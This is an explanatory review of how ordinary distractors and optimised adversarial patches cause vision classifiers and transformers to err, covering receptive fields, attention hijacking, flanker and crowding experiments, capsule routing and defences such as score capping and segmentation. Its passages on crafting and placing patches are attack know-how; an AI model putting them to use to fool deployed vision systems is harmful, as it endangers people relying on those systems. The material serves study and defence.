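# How distractors and adversarial patches mislead vision models, and what reduces the errors

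## Distractors, adversarial patches and how networks combine image regions

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. It may label an object correctly when the object appears alone but mislabel it when something else is in the image. The object it should label is the *target*. A *distractor* is any other object, text or pattern in the image that nobody optimised to fool the model. An *adversarial patch* is a visible pattern in a small region of the image whose pixels an attacker has optimised by computer until the model errs.

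Ordinary distractors can cause networks to mislabel images. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) examines photographs that two different networks got wrong. Both networks labelled a cleaver "Granny Smith" because pieces of green cucumber at the top of the picture had apple-like edges. They labelled a miniskirt "book jacket" because of lettering in the photograph. A *flanker* is a distractor that an experimenter places at a controlled distance from the target. *Crowding*, a term from research on human sight, is the failure to recognise a target because of nearby flankers that do not cover it. *Uncrowding* is the recovery that sometimes follows when the experimenter adds more flankers that form a group with the first ones.

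Adversarial patches have a much larger effect while covering much less of the image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and the network VGG16 classified the image as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When they laid a printed sticker next to the banana, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. As a control, they pasted a picture of a real toaster into images at the same range of sizes. It fooled the networks much less often, so the patch's effect came from its optimised pattern and not just from looking like a toaster. Brown and colleagues suspect that the training task is the cause. Each training image has one label even if it shows several things, so on their account a network learns to detect the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object.

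Both differ from the disturbance that first drew attention to the problem, faint noise spread over the whole image. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, define an adversarial example as an altered input on which the classifier's label changes while a human annotator's label stays the same. With faint noise the attacker may alter every pixel, but each by no more than a tiny amount. A patch attacker may alter the pixels in one region without limit and must leave the rest alone. If x is the clean image, z the content of the patch, and m a mask equal to 1 inside the patch region and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

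x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · z.

### From local features to one answer

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter computes a number from a window a few pixels wide. The next layer applies its own filters to those numbers. After many layers, the network holds a coarse grid of *local features*, each a list of numbers describing one part of the picture. The *receptive field* of a unit is the part of the image that can influence it. This field grows with depth. In an example from *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), three layers of 3 × 3 filters give a field of 7 × 7 pixels. Layers that skip positions make the field grow much faster. According to *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), each local feature in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, has a field of 483 × 483 pixels. That is larger than the usual 224 × 224 input.

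Pixels within a unit's receptive field do not all influence it equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that central pixels reach the unit by many more paths than pixels at the edge, so influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian curve. In their simplified networks, the theoretical field widens in proportion to the number of layers n, but the effective field widens only in proportion to √n. A patch near the edge of the theoretical field can therefore have very little effect on the unit.

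*Pooling* merges the features of several positions into one value, by averaging them or taking the maximum. A typical convolutional network averages the whole grid at the end and passes the result to a final layer that computes one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Averaging and the final layer are both linear, so scoring each cell for each class and then averaging the scores gives the same result. Xiang and colleagues use this to find which label each cell supports. Brendel and Bethge built a network, BagNet, whose cells have deliberately small fields, and found that good accuracy requires little more than averaging these cells' scores. With fields of 33 × 33 pixels, the right label was among BagNet's five highest scores for 87.6 per cent of images in ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class test.

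The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead starts by cutting the image into squares. It turns each square into a *token*, a feature vector that the network updates layer by layer. A 224 × 224 image cut into squares of 16 × 16 pixels gives 196 tokens in a 14 × 14 grid. The transformer literature also calls these squares "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. An extra class token, which belongs to no square, collects the information for the final decision, though some models average all the tokens instead.

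Tokens exchange information through *attention*. Each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies a token's query with the keys of all tokens, and a function called softmax turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's new content is the average of all the values under those weights. For the whole set of tokens at once,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

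where d is the length of the key vectors. Every square can influence every other from the first layer on, and the weights depend on the picture itself.

That dependence can protect a transformer from ordinary damage but expose it to adversarial patches. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained a small transformer (DeiT-small) and a ResNet-50 the same way, then damaged some of the 196 squares in each image. With ordinary corruptions on 32 squares, the transformer failed on 1.8 per cent of images and the ResNet on 3.7 per cent. With a single optimised square, the transformer failed on 61.5 per cent and the ResNet on 30.6 per cent. Attention maps showed low weights on the ordinary damage and high weights on the optimised square. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain that the queries of many tokens lie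 close together, so a patch that moves its own key towards that cluster can draw attention weight from nearly all of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a network classifies an image by adding up class scores over a 14 × 14 grid of cells. The target covers 60 cells, each of which adds 2 to the true class, for a total of 120. All other scores are zero. An attacker then places a patch over 2 × 2 background cells to push a wrong class. The four cells must together exceed 120, so they must average more than 30 each, over fifteen times the score of an object cell. Capping every cell's score at 5 prevents the attack. The object's total stays at 120 because its cells score only 2, while the patch can add at most 20 to the wrong class.

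The same comparison for other disturbances comes out very differently.

| Disturbance | Cells influenced | Score per cell needed to pass 120 | Most it can reach under a cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, influence confined to its own cells | 4 | more than 30 | 20: fails |
| Same patch, influence spread over 8 × 8 cells | 64 | more than 1.875 | 320: can win |
| Ordinary distractor at normal strength | 61 or more | 2 | cap has no effect |
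| Faint noise over the whole image | 196 | more than about 0.61 | 980: can win |

Large receptive fields produce the spread in the second row. In the worst case, according to Xiang and colleagues, a patch p pixels wide can touch at most ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉ cells along each side, where r is the width of the receptive field, s is the distance between neighbouring cells, and the brackets mean rounding up. On a 224-pixel image, the cells are 16 pixels apart and the patch is 32 pixels wide, so receptive fields 97 pixels wide (a fifth of ResNet-50's) give exactly 8 cells a side. The total of 320 is an upper limit, since the outer cells respond weakly for the reason Luo and colleagues give. But the patch no longer needs a total close to 320. Its cells need only average just below the strength of a normal object cell, and any cap that excluded that would exclude the object too.

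In a real network, a patch can make more cells support a wrong label and raise their scores for it at the same time. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images with a patch covering 3 per cent of the pixels. The share of cells supporting a wrong label rose from 59.9 to 84.4 per cent, and some cells' scores for the wrong class were extremely large. The network misclassified 99.9 per cent of the images.

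The ordinary distractor in the third row has the higher total because it covers more cells than the target, even though none of its cells has an unusual score. Small targets are easier to outscore. An object of 15 cells totals 30, so 16 cells of something else at the same score per cell exceed it. A patch's position also matters. A patch stuck on the object removes the evidence from the four cells it covers, so the true class drops to 112 and the patch needs only a little over 28 per cell to exceed it.

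The rule for combining cells matters just as much. If the network took the maximum instead of the sum, a single cell above 2 would determine the result. Attention can come close to taking the maximum. In a controlled calculation, Lovisotto and colleagues counted an attack as successful when at least 95 per cent of the queries gave the attacked token a weight of 0.99 or more. At that weight, a token of ordinary strength outweighs all the others combined, so capping its value would not help.

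The example is simplified in that its cells do not interact. In BagNet, parts of the image that are far enough apart do not interact either. Brendel and Bethge found that this is nearly true of VGG16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks.

### Where a remedy can act

One remedy is *adversarial training*, which generates attacked images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. In the example, it would lower the 30 that a patch cell can produce. But it sets no hard limit, so a pattern unlike those seen in training might still reach 30.

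It can also keep receptive fields small, which limits how far influence spreads. The patch then falls under the first row of the table rather than the second, but the network loses some ordinary accuracy. BagNet with 17-pixel fields is only as accurate as AlexNet, a network from 2012.

Another way to reduce the errors is to change how the network combines features. The cap does this, as does masking the few cells with the most suspicious scores. In networks with small receptive fields, either can support a mathematical proof of robustness. For transformers, Gu and colleagues smooth the attention weights so that no single token dominates. A *grouping stage* assigns features to separate objects before the decision, so the network sums a distractor's 61 cells separately from the target's 120, but it must still choose the right group.

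The last option is to control which regions enter the sum. *Object segmentation* marks the pixels of the target so that the rest can be ignored, while *patch segmentation* marks the pixels of a suspected adversarial patch so that they can be removed. In the example, object segmentation keeps only the 60 object cells. This removes the background patch and the ordinary distractor, but it does not remove a patch stuck on the object. Patch segmentation removes the four patch cells wherever they are, which takes away at most 8 of the target's 120 points, but it leaves an ordinary distractor in the sum.

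Object segmentation can also help an attacker. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, used a segmentation network to find the object and put a ready-made patch on it. Against ResNet-50, the patch succeeded 46 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent at random positions.

### Threat models and measures

A result about adversarial patches means little without its *threat model*, the statement of what the attacker can do and knows. The threat model has to specify the size and number of patches, where they can be placed and how much the attacker knows about the vision model.

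*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) enlarged a patch worn by a person in front of a defended detector, and the defence stopped working as the patch grew. Xiang and colleagues allow the attacker one contiguous region anywhere in the image, including on top of the object, and assume that the defender knows an upper limit on its size. *CertMask* (2025) makes nearly the same assumption for a rectangle of known size. Lovisotto and colleagues fix the patch's position in advance, which makes the attacker weaker.

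Kimhi and colleagues pasted a 50 × 50 pixel patch, about 5 per cent of the image, into ImageNet pictures and ran ResNet-50 on them. At random positions, the patch changed 32 per cent of the correct answers. When they tried a dense grid of positions on every image, at least one position changed the answer in 94 per cent of the images. Part of the 94 per cent presumably comes from the patch covering the object, which a plain grey square would also do.

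In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters and gradients, while in a *black-box* attack they do not. A black-box attacker may still send queries to the model and read its answers, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Recent work often falls between the two. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the attacker builds a patch with full access to one person detector and hopes it also works on unknown ones. In *TAPDreamer* (2026), an attack on robot controllers, the attacker has the public image encoder and a few demonstration frames, but no access to the parts that predict the scene and choose actions. An *adaptive* attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one and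 is harder to carry out.

Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, giving a *clean accuracy* of 80 per cent. If an attack causes errors on 600 of those 800, the *attack success rate* is 75 per cent. The model still labels 200 images correctly, so its *robust accuracy* under that attack is 20 per cent. If a proof shows that, for 120 of the images, no patch of the stated size can change the model's correct answer, the *certified accuracy* is 12 per cent. Certified accuracy can never exceed robust accuracy under an attack that the proof covers, and a better attack can lower robust accuracy towards the certified figure.

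Papers measure errors differently, so their results may not be directly comparable. Gu and colleagues count only images that both of the models under comparison classify correctly. Some papers report how often the model outputs the attacker's chosen label, which is a stricter test than counting any wrong label. Object detectors, which draw boxes around several objects, are scored by mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or misplaces the boxes.

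### Kinds of evidence

A flanker experiment changes one thing at a time, such as the distance between flanker and target, so it can show that nearness causes errors. It doesn't measure how often such arrangements occur outside the laboratory. Measurements on cluttered photographs and robot scenes give a better idea of that, but they make it harder to identify which part of the clutter caused the errors.

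A successful attack experiment proves that a harmful patch exists under its threat model, but a failed one is only weak evidence that none exists, because a better search might have found one. Trials of defences have the same weakness, since they only measure performance against the attacks that were tried. Xiang and colleagues warn that an adaptive white-box attacker usually defeats defences tested only in this way. A mathematical proof covers every patch within the threat model, tested or not, but it doesn't cover larger patches or the images it fails to certify.

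Physical trials test whether a patch still works when it is printed and placed in front of a camera. *AdvScene* (2026) examines how the effect of a fixed patch on a real surface changes with viewpoint, distance, camera pose and surroundings. The results hold for the patches and scenes in the trial, and a patch that fails at one distance may work at another.

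## Flanker experiments on standard networks

Experiments on crowding in neural networks borrow their designs from decades of earlier psychological research on people. Typically, a person looks at a fixed point while a letter appears briefly off to one side. The angle between the fixed point and the letter is the letter's *eccentricity*. According to Bouma's law, flankers interfere only when their distance from the target is less than about half its eccentricity. For a letter 10 degrees from the fixed point, only flankers within about 5 degrees of the letter interfere.

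Flankers also interfere more when they resemble the target in colour, shape or orientation, so a black letter is harder to identify among black neighbours than among white ones. Most explanations assume that the visual system pools the features of target and flankers, much as a network does. Cicchini, D'Errico and Burr (2022), in *Crowding results from optimal integration of visual targets with contextual information*, argue that this pooling is useful. They asked people to reproduce the tilt of an oval near two others. The flankers biased the answers towards their own tilt by up to 5 degrees, but the total error was lower when the tilts were similar (about 11 degrees) than when they were very different (about 15). Neighbouring parts of a natural scene are often alike, so averaging over them usually helps.

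Uncrowding is harder to explain by pooling. *Beyond Bouma's window* (Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, 2019) collects experiments in which people looked at a *vernier*, two short vertical lines one above the other with a tiny sideways offset, and said which way the offset went. A square around the vernier made this much harder, but adding more squares on either side gradually made it easier again. The full row of seven squares was 17 degrees long, so its ends were far outside Bouma's limit, yet they affected how well people judged an offset of less than a tenth of a degree. If the visual system simply pooled everything near the target, seven squares should do at least as much harm as one.

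### Digits with flankers

In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) trained small convolutional networks to recognise the even digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the main experiments, each training image showed a single digit 120 pixels wide, somewhere along the horizontal midline of a 1,920 × 1,920 pixel image. The test images added either one flanker beside the digit or two identical flankers, one on each side. The flankers were odd digits, printed letters in many typefaces (from notMNIST) or handwritten characters (from Omniglot).

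All the networks had three rounds of filtering and max pooling, followed by one layer that chose the digit. They differed in how quickly pooling shrank the grid of features:

- With "no total pooling", the grid was still 42 × 42 cells when it reached the last layer.
- With "progressive pooling", each round shrank the grid by about half or more, until a single cell was left.
- With "at end pooling", the grid stayed large until the last step, when each filter passed on only its highest response anywhere in the image.

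Flankers lowered accuracy in all three versions of the network. Two flankers did at least as much harm as one, and accuracy improved as the flankers moved away from the target. The target's distance from the image centre made no difference, unlike in people, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. The version with no total pooling was the worst at recognising a digit without flankers. Volokitin and colleagues think pooling helps a network recognise a digit wherever it appears, so removing it to avoid crowding also makes single digits harder to recognise.

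According to the paper's abstract, pooling in early layers increases crowding. The evidence for this comes from a different network, described below, which pools across copies of the image at several scales. The comparison of the three spatial schemes does not establish the claim.

Similarity to the target does not fully explain how much each type of flanker interfered. Omniglot characters interfered slightly less than odd digits, which fits the human pattern of less interference from flankers that look less like the target. But printed notMNIST letters look even less like handwritten digits, and they interfered far more than either. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to the amount of white in the flankers. About 40 per cent of the pixels in a notMNIST image are white, compared with about 20 per cent in the other two sets, and the letters also have more edges for the filters to respond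 to. With at-end pooling, a flanker replaces the target's contribution to a filter if it produces that filter's highest response at any one position. The printed letters differ from the digits in both shape and brightness, so the experiment would have needed letters thinned to the same amount of white to separate the two effects.

Training on images with flankers did not solve the problem. Volokitin and colleagues trained networks to recognise even digits with an odd digit 120 pixels away on each side. At that spacing, the networks recognised flanked digits better than isolated ones, and they did best when the test images had two flankers, as in training. When the flankers were moved out to 240 pixels, accuracy fell below the level for isolated digits, even though wider spacing should make the task easier. The networks had apparently learned to recognise even digits with something attached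 to both sides, rather than to ignore flankers in general. Training on every arrangement would take far too many images.

### What resizing leaves of the digit

Volokitin and colleagues shrank each image from 1,920 to 60 pixels a side, a factor of 32, before feeding it to these networks. A digit 120 pixels wide became 3.75 pixels wide, so the network had to tell a 6 from an 8 using about 14 pixels, compared with 784 in an original MNIST image.

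At the closest spacing, the centres of the target and flanker are only 3.75 pixels apart, and the squares that contain them touch. The filters in the first layer are 5 pixels wide, which is wider than the digit. Some of the interference therefore arises without pooling, in the first layer or even in the resizing, where one pixel can mix the edges of two characters.

By the third layer, each filter response depends on a window 17 pixels wide, equivalent to 544 pixels of the original scene. With flankers on both sides, any window that contains the whole target also contains part of a flanker, unless the flankers' centres are more than about 330 pixels from the target's. This helps explain why spacing had an effect even in the network that took a single maximum over the whole image. The window size may also explain why the training failed. Three digits at the trained spacing span 360 pixels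 and fit inside one window, so a filter can learn them as a single shape, but at a spacing of 240 pixels they span 600 pixels and no longer fit.

The comparisons between one and two flankers, and between near and far flankers, remain valid because all the images were shrunk in the same way. But the experiment measured crowding among characters that were barely legible to the network, so it doesn't show how much a flanker would harm recognition of an object 100 pixels wide.

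### The network that sees the centre more sharply

Volokitin and colleagues also tested an *eccentricity-dependent* network, modelled on the human eye, which sees fine detail only at the point where it is looking. The network receives 11 square crops of the image, all centred on the same point. The smallest is 60 pixels wide, and each subsequent crop is √2 times wider than the one before, up to the full 1,920 pixels. Every crop is resized to 60 × 60 pixels, so the small crops show the centre in detail and the large ones show the whole scene coarsely. The network applies the same filters to every crop and merges the results by taking the maximum across scales.

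Without brightness adjustment between the crops, this network recognised a flanked digit at the image centre even though it had trained only on isolated digits. It failed away from the centre. One flanker on the side of the target nearer the centre reduced accuracy as much as two, because that flanker occupied the sharper part of the image. Merging the scales right after the first layer produced more crowding than merging them at the end.

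The researchers then pasted digits into photographs of places. The standard network could not recognise the digits at all. The eccentricity-dependent network could, but only near the centre and only without *contrast normalisation*, a step that evens out the brightness of the crops. Without this step, the small crops have the highest proportion of bright pixels and dominate the maximum taken across scales. Normalisation gives all scales equal influence, which makes accuracy the same everywhere but removes the advantage at the centre.

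Volokitin and colleagues conclude that the network is robust to clutter if something else directs it to the target. The crop sizes suggest a simpler description, that the network succeeds where cropping has already removed the flankers and preserved the detail. For a digit at the exact centre, the 120-pixel crop contains only the digit, and resizing makes it 60 pixels wide, 16 times as wide as in the standard network's input. The two smaller crops show only parts of the digit. Flankers 120 pixels away do not appear in any of the three. A digit 500 pixels from the centre appears whole only in the two largest crops, where it is at most about 5 pixels wide. The paper does not test a standard network on the same 120-pixel crop, so it cannot show that the design adds anything beyond the effect of cropping. It does show that recognition works very well if something first chooses the right region.

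### Letters on larger networks

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019) objected in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* that these networks were too small to represent modern object recognition and that the repeated crops favoured whatever was in the middle. They used three larger networks: SimpleNet (their variant of AlexNet), VGG-16, and DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network in which layers also receive the outputs of several earlier layers.

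The networks learned eight letters and two classes of background photographs. The letter always appeared 56 pixels to the left of the centre of a 224 × 224 image (to the right in a control experiment). For the tests, the researchers added one or two flanking letters 25 to 45 pixels from the target, in all directions around it, in two sizes and in black or white. In many runs, they also reduced the image's sharpness towards the edges to imitate human vision.

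The networks differed greatly in how much accuracy they lost to flankers. SimpleNet recognised 97 per cent of isolated letters but 35 per cent or fewer with a single flanker, and moving the flanker farther away hardly helped. Lonnqvist and colleagues extrapolated that the flanker would stop interfering only at 218 pixels, almost the width of the image. VGG-16 was worse on isolated letters, at 73 per cent, but lost less accuracy when flankers were added. DenseNet-121 lost little accuracy with one flanker and recovered once the flanker was far enough away. With two flankers, it had still not recovered at 45 pixels, whereas Bouma's law predicts that flankers would stop interfering for a person at about 29 pixels.

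The networks resembled people in some respects. Closer flankers usually did more harm, and flankers on the line between the target and the image centre did more harm than those at right angles to it. Other comparisons came out differently:

| Property | People | Networks tested by Lonnqvist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Letter size | Little effect on crowding | Affected accuracy, in different directions in different networks |
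| Black or white flankers | The target's own colour interferes more | No consistent difference |
| Inner or outer flanker | Outer interferes more | Inner interferes more |
| Wrong answers | Often the flanker's identity | The flanker hardly more often than any other letter |

The last row shows that the networks' errors almost never favoured the flanker's letter. They often would have if the networks had reported the flanker in place of the target, so the flanker seems to have corrupted the target's features instead. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that local pooling is the main cause. This explanation fits DenseNet better than SimpleNet, where a flanker interfered from almost any position. SimpleNet ends in layers that connect to every position in the image, and its training images never had a letter at the flanker positions, so it had not learned to ignore one there.

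Training data also influenced where crowding occurred. DenseNet was more accurate with flankers above the target (95 per cent) than below it (89 per cent). The researchers suspected that this was because the background photographs had little useful detail in their upper halves. When they trained a network on the same photographs upside down, accuracy was about the same with flankers above the target (60 per cent) as below it (59 per cent). If the photographs were the whole cause, the difference would have reversed. The much lower accuracy also shows how far separately trained networks can differ. Letters that the networks had not learned, S and H, had erratic effects as flankers, and in one network a flanker at most positions raised accuracy. Many conditions were tested with only one or two training runs, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

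### Why more flankers don't help

Doerig and colleagues tested AlexNet for uncrowding. They left the network unchanged and trained a small classifier on the outputs of each of several layers to identify the direction of a vernier's offset. Each run used 250,000 training images, which contained only isolated verniers of varying size and position. The test images contained a vernier alone, with one square around it, or with a row of seven squares.

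AlexNet showed crowding but not uncrowding. In most convolutional layers, the classifiers identified the offset of an isolated vernier nearly every time. Adding one square lowered accuracy sharply, and in several layers the classifiers could no longer read the offset. Accuracy with seven squares was never higher than with one in any layer, and was often lower.

AlexNet is a *feedforward* network, so information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Each early filter covers a small window of the image, and a square outside that window cannot change its output. Later layers have windows large enough to cover the whole row, but by then the vernier's fine offset is already mixed with the lines of the nearest square. The later layers may well represent a row of squares, but without connections back to the early layers, they cannot use that representation to separate the central square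 from the vernier. Extra squares can only add more irrelevant features to the mixture.

The classifiers had never seen a square during training, so some of the loss could come from unfamiliar input rather than from pooling. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain why people find the seven squares easier than one.

Doerig and colleagues compared AlexNet with a range of models of human vision on up to 40 arrangements of squares, circles, stars and other shapes. Nearly all the models produced crowding, but only one consistently produced uncrowding. This was a variation of LAMINART, which links aligned contours into groups and lets elements interfere only within their own group. In this model, a signal lands somewhere in the image and spreads along connected contours, separating whatever it reaches from the rest. A single square is so close to the vernier that the signal usually reaches both. In a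 long row of squares, the signal can land in many places well away from the vernier, so the model more often separates the squares and leaves the vernier in its own group.

The model only partly succeeded. It sometimes grouped shapes that people keep apart, and it could not handle stars or irregular shapes, which have lines at more angles than it represents. The researchers also chose the best average landing place for each arrangement, though they argue that a long row would be easier to hit even without that choice.

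They do not claim that feedforward networks can never show uncrowding, because any network with feedback can be unrolled into a feedforward one with many more layers. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, also reject only certain kinds of network as models of human vision, because adding an explicit segmentation stage can produce uncrowding. Capsule networks are one attempt to build such a stage.

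AlexNet's failure also doesn't settle the question for transformers. Attention lets every token affect every other from the first layer, so distant squares could in principle change how the network treats the one around the vernier. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides images that could be used to test whether trained transformers do this. Its toolbox contains 30 image sets based on psychological experiments, including one for crowding and uncrowding adapted from Doerig and colleagues. The paper tested 15 networks, several of them transformers, on nine of the sets, but not on the crowding set.

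### Where current encoders lose the target

A network can fail on a cluttered image because its features no longer contain the target, or because the last step fails to extract it. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, distinguished between these causes in transformers trained on images and captions. They kept the image encoder *frozen*, with its parameters unchanged, and varied only the *readout*, the step that combines the encoder's tokens into one vector for a small classifier.

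The main encoder, SigLIP, turns a 384 × 384 image into 729 tokens. Each test image contained one target among 10 to 50 distractors on a white background. The target was a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, which gives six possible answers. Some distractors had the target's colour but a different shape, and others had its shape but a different colour, so the classifier had to detect the right colour and shape in the same object.

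They compared four readouts:

- The *average* readout takes the mean of all the tokens.
- The *summary* readout uses the single vector that the pretrained model itself provides for the whole image.
- The *foveated* readout takes a weighted average. It learns one query vector q and gives token xᵢ a score equal to the product of q with a normalised copy of xᵢ, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into weights. Nobody tells it where the target is, and it learns only from whether the final answer was right.
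- The *oracle* readout averages only the tokens that overlap the target, using its known position. It could not work in practice, but it shows how much information the tokens contain.

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading because a classifier can guess from the overall mixture of colours and shapes. The researchers therefore made a second version of each test image in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with other objects. This changed the correct answer but kept the totals of each colour and shape the same. A pair counted as correct only if the classifier got both versions right. With six possible answers, random guessing succeeds on 1 pair in 36, or 2.8 per cent.

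| Readout | Target alone (%) | Both versions right (%) | Ordinary accuracy, 10–19 distractors (%) | Ordinary accuracy, 40 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 100.0 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 42.2 |
| Average | 100.0 | 3.5 | 65.7 | 44.8 |
| Foveated | 99.6 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 96.0 |
| Oracle | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The oracle's 99.3 per cent shows that the target's colour and shape were still in the tokens after the encoder had processed the whole crowded image. The readout lost this information when it merged the tokens. The foveated readout recovered nearly all of it with a single learned query, so the target was not hard to find.

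The average and summary readouts were well above the 17 per cent chance level in ordinary accuracy but close to chance on pairs. This would happen if they relied on totals, because two images with the same totals would get the same answer, and one of the two answers must be wrong. The effect of the distractors confirmed this. Raising the number of distractors with the target's shape from one to three increased the average readout's accuracy by 28 points, while the same increase in distractors with the other possible target shape lowered it by 25. The foveated readout's accuracy barely changed.

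Averaging explains the rest. If changing the target alters M of the N tokens and leaves the others nearly unchanged, the average moves by only M/N of the typical change in those M tokens. The target was about 28 pixels wide and each token covers 14 × 14 pixels, so the target overlapped 4 to 9 of the 729 tokens, or about 1 per cent. Changes to the distractors affect many more tokens. Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured how much each readout's vector varied when they redrew the distractors, relative to how much it moved when they changed the target. This ratio rose from 7 to 15 for the average readout as the number of distractors grew, but stayed near 0.3 for the foveated readout.

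Two other encoders, CLIP and SigLIP 2, showed the same pattern. The average and summary readouts got at most 8.7 per cent of pairs right, while the foveated readout got at least 97.5 per cent. The gap was smaller in a version with only black shapes, where SigLIP 2's average readout got 59 per cent of pairs right, against a chance level of 25 per cent, and the foveated readout got 94 per cent.

These results concern the amount of clutter, whereas the earlier flanker experiments varied its distance from the target. Michalkiewicz and colleagues did not control the spacing between target and distractors, so they cannot say whether the encoder follows anything like Bouma's law. They also trained their readouts on cluttered scenes, and the average and summary readouts still failed. The networks of Lonnqvist and colleagues, and those in the main experiments of Volokitin and colleagues, learned their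 targets only in isolation.

### From drawn scenes to photographs and attacks

In a photograph, a nearby object can also change the lighting, cover part of the target or make some labels more likely than others. The drawn digits and letters had none of these complications, so the drop in accuracy came from the flankers. The size of the drop doesn't apply to photographs, however, because real objects have more cues than a digit 4 pixels wide, and their surroundings sometimes help to identify them.

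Michalkiewicz and colleagues ran one test on photographs, each containing two objects of the same kind in different colours, such as two animals. The classifier had to name the colour of each object in answer to questions like "What color is the above animal?". The foveated readout, which now built its query from the question, got both colours right in 17 per cent of pairs, compared with 4.3 per cent for the average readout and 2.3 per cent for a classifier given only the questions. The readouts ranked in the same order as in the drawn scenes, but selection corrected a much smaller share of the errors. Even the oracle reached only 33 per cent, which the researchers attribute largely to inaccurate labels and objects with several colours, problems that the drawn scenes avoid. The gap between 17 and 33 per cent suggests that finding the right animal from a question is harder than finding a coloured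 circle that always looks the same.

The flankers in both the drawn scenes and the photographs were ordinary characters and shapes, none of them optimised to mislead the model, so these experiments do not measure resistance to attack. A readout that ignores 50 ordinary distractors might still fail against one optimised patch, because it relies on giving the target most of the weight. In the photograph test, the foveated readout gave an average of 62 per cent of its weight to a single token. If an attacker could make a patch match the query better than the target does, the patch would receive that weight instead, much as in the attention attacks of Lovisotto and colleagues.

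## Flanker experiments and attacks on networks with grouping stages

AlexNet showed no uncrowding because its features had already mixed the vernier with the nearest square. A grouping stage is meant to keep the two separate. Capsule networks are the best-tested networks with such a stage. Researchers have tested them with both flankers and adversarial attacks, so the results give some evidence on whether a network that handles one also handles the other.

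### Routing by agreement

A *capsule* is a small group of units whose outputs form one vector. The vector's direction describes properties of a shape, such as its tilt, and its length gives the network's confidence that the shape is present. *Routing by agreement* assigns the parts represented by lower capsules to the whole objects represented by higher ones.

*Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a triangle and a rectangle that could form either a house or a boat. The triangle's tilt fits an upside-down house, while the rectangle's tilt fits a house that leans to one side. Both parts fit a boat at the same tilt, so routing strengthens the boat capsule and weakens the house capsule.

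The procedure has four steps:

1. Lower capsule i multiplies its vector uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ. The result is its *vote* for what higher capsule j should contain.
2. Each lower capsule divides a total weight of 1 among the higher capsules. Its share for capsule j is the *coupling* cᵢⱼ. The shares normally start out equal.
3. Each higher capsule adds up its votes, weighted by the couplings. A squashing function then shortens the sum to a length below 1, which gives the capsule's output vⱼ.
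4. The network takes the dot product of each vote with the output of the capsule that received it, and adds this to a running score bᵢⱼ. Softmax turns the scores into new couplings, cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ).

Steps 3 and 4 repeat a fixed number of times for every image, while the matrices stay as training left them.

Suppose two lower capsules both vote (1, 0) for object A, but vote (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for object B. All couplings start at 0.50. The weighted votes for A add up to (1, 0), and those for B cancel out. The usual squashing function turns a length L into L² / (1 + L²), so A's output is (0.5, 0) and B's is zero. Each vote for A has a dot product of 0.5 with A's output, and each vote for B has a dot product of 0 with B's output. The new coupling to A is exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(0)) = 1.65 / 2.65, or about 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for B. A second update raises the coupling to A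 to about 0.75.

### Verniers inside groups of shapes

Doerig and colleagues built networks with two convolutional layers followed by two capsule layers. Each training image showed either a vernier or a group of one, three or five identical shapes, drawn from six types such as squares, circles and stars. The networks learned to classify the shapes, count them and identify the direction of the vernier's offset. No training image combined a vernier with a shape, so the networks could not memorise how to classify flanked verniers.

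A single shape around the vernier lowered the networks' accuracy, and adding more shapes of the same type raised it again. Accuracy usually did not recover when five flankers alternated between two types, as in people. Placing the vernier outside the row of flankers caused no drop, so the mere presence of other shapes did not explain the loss of accuracy. The results are averages over ten networks, and small changes to the networks' settings did not alter the pattern.

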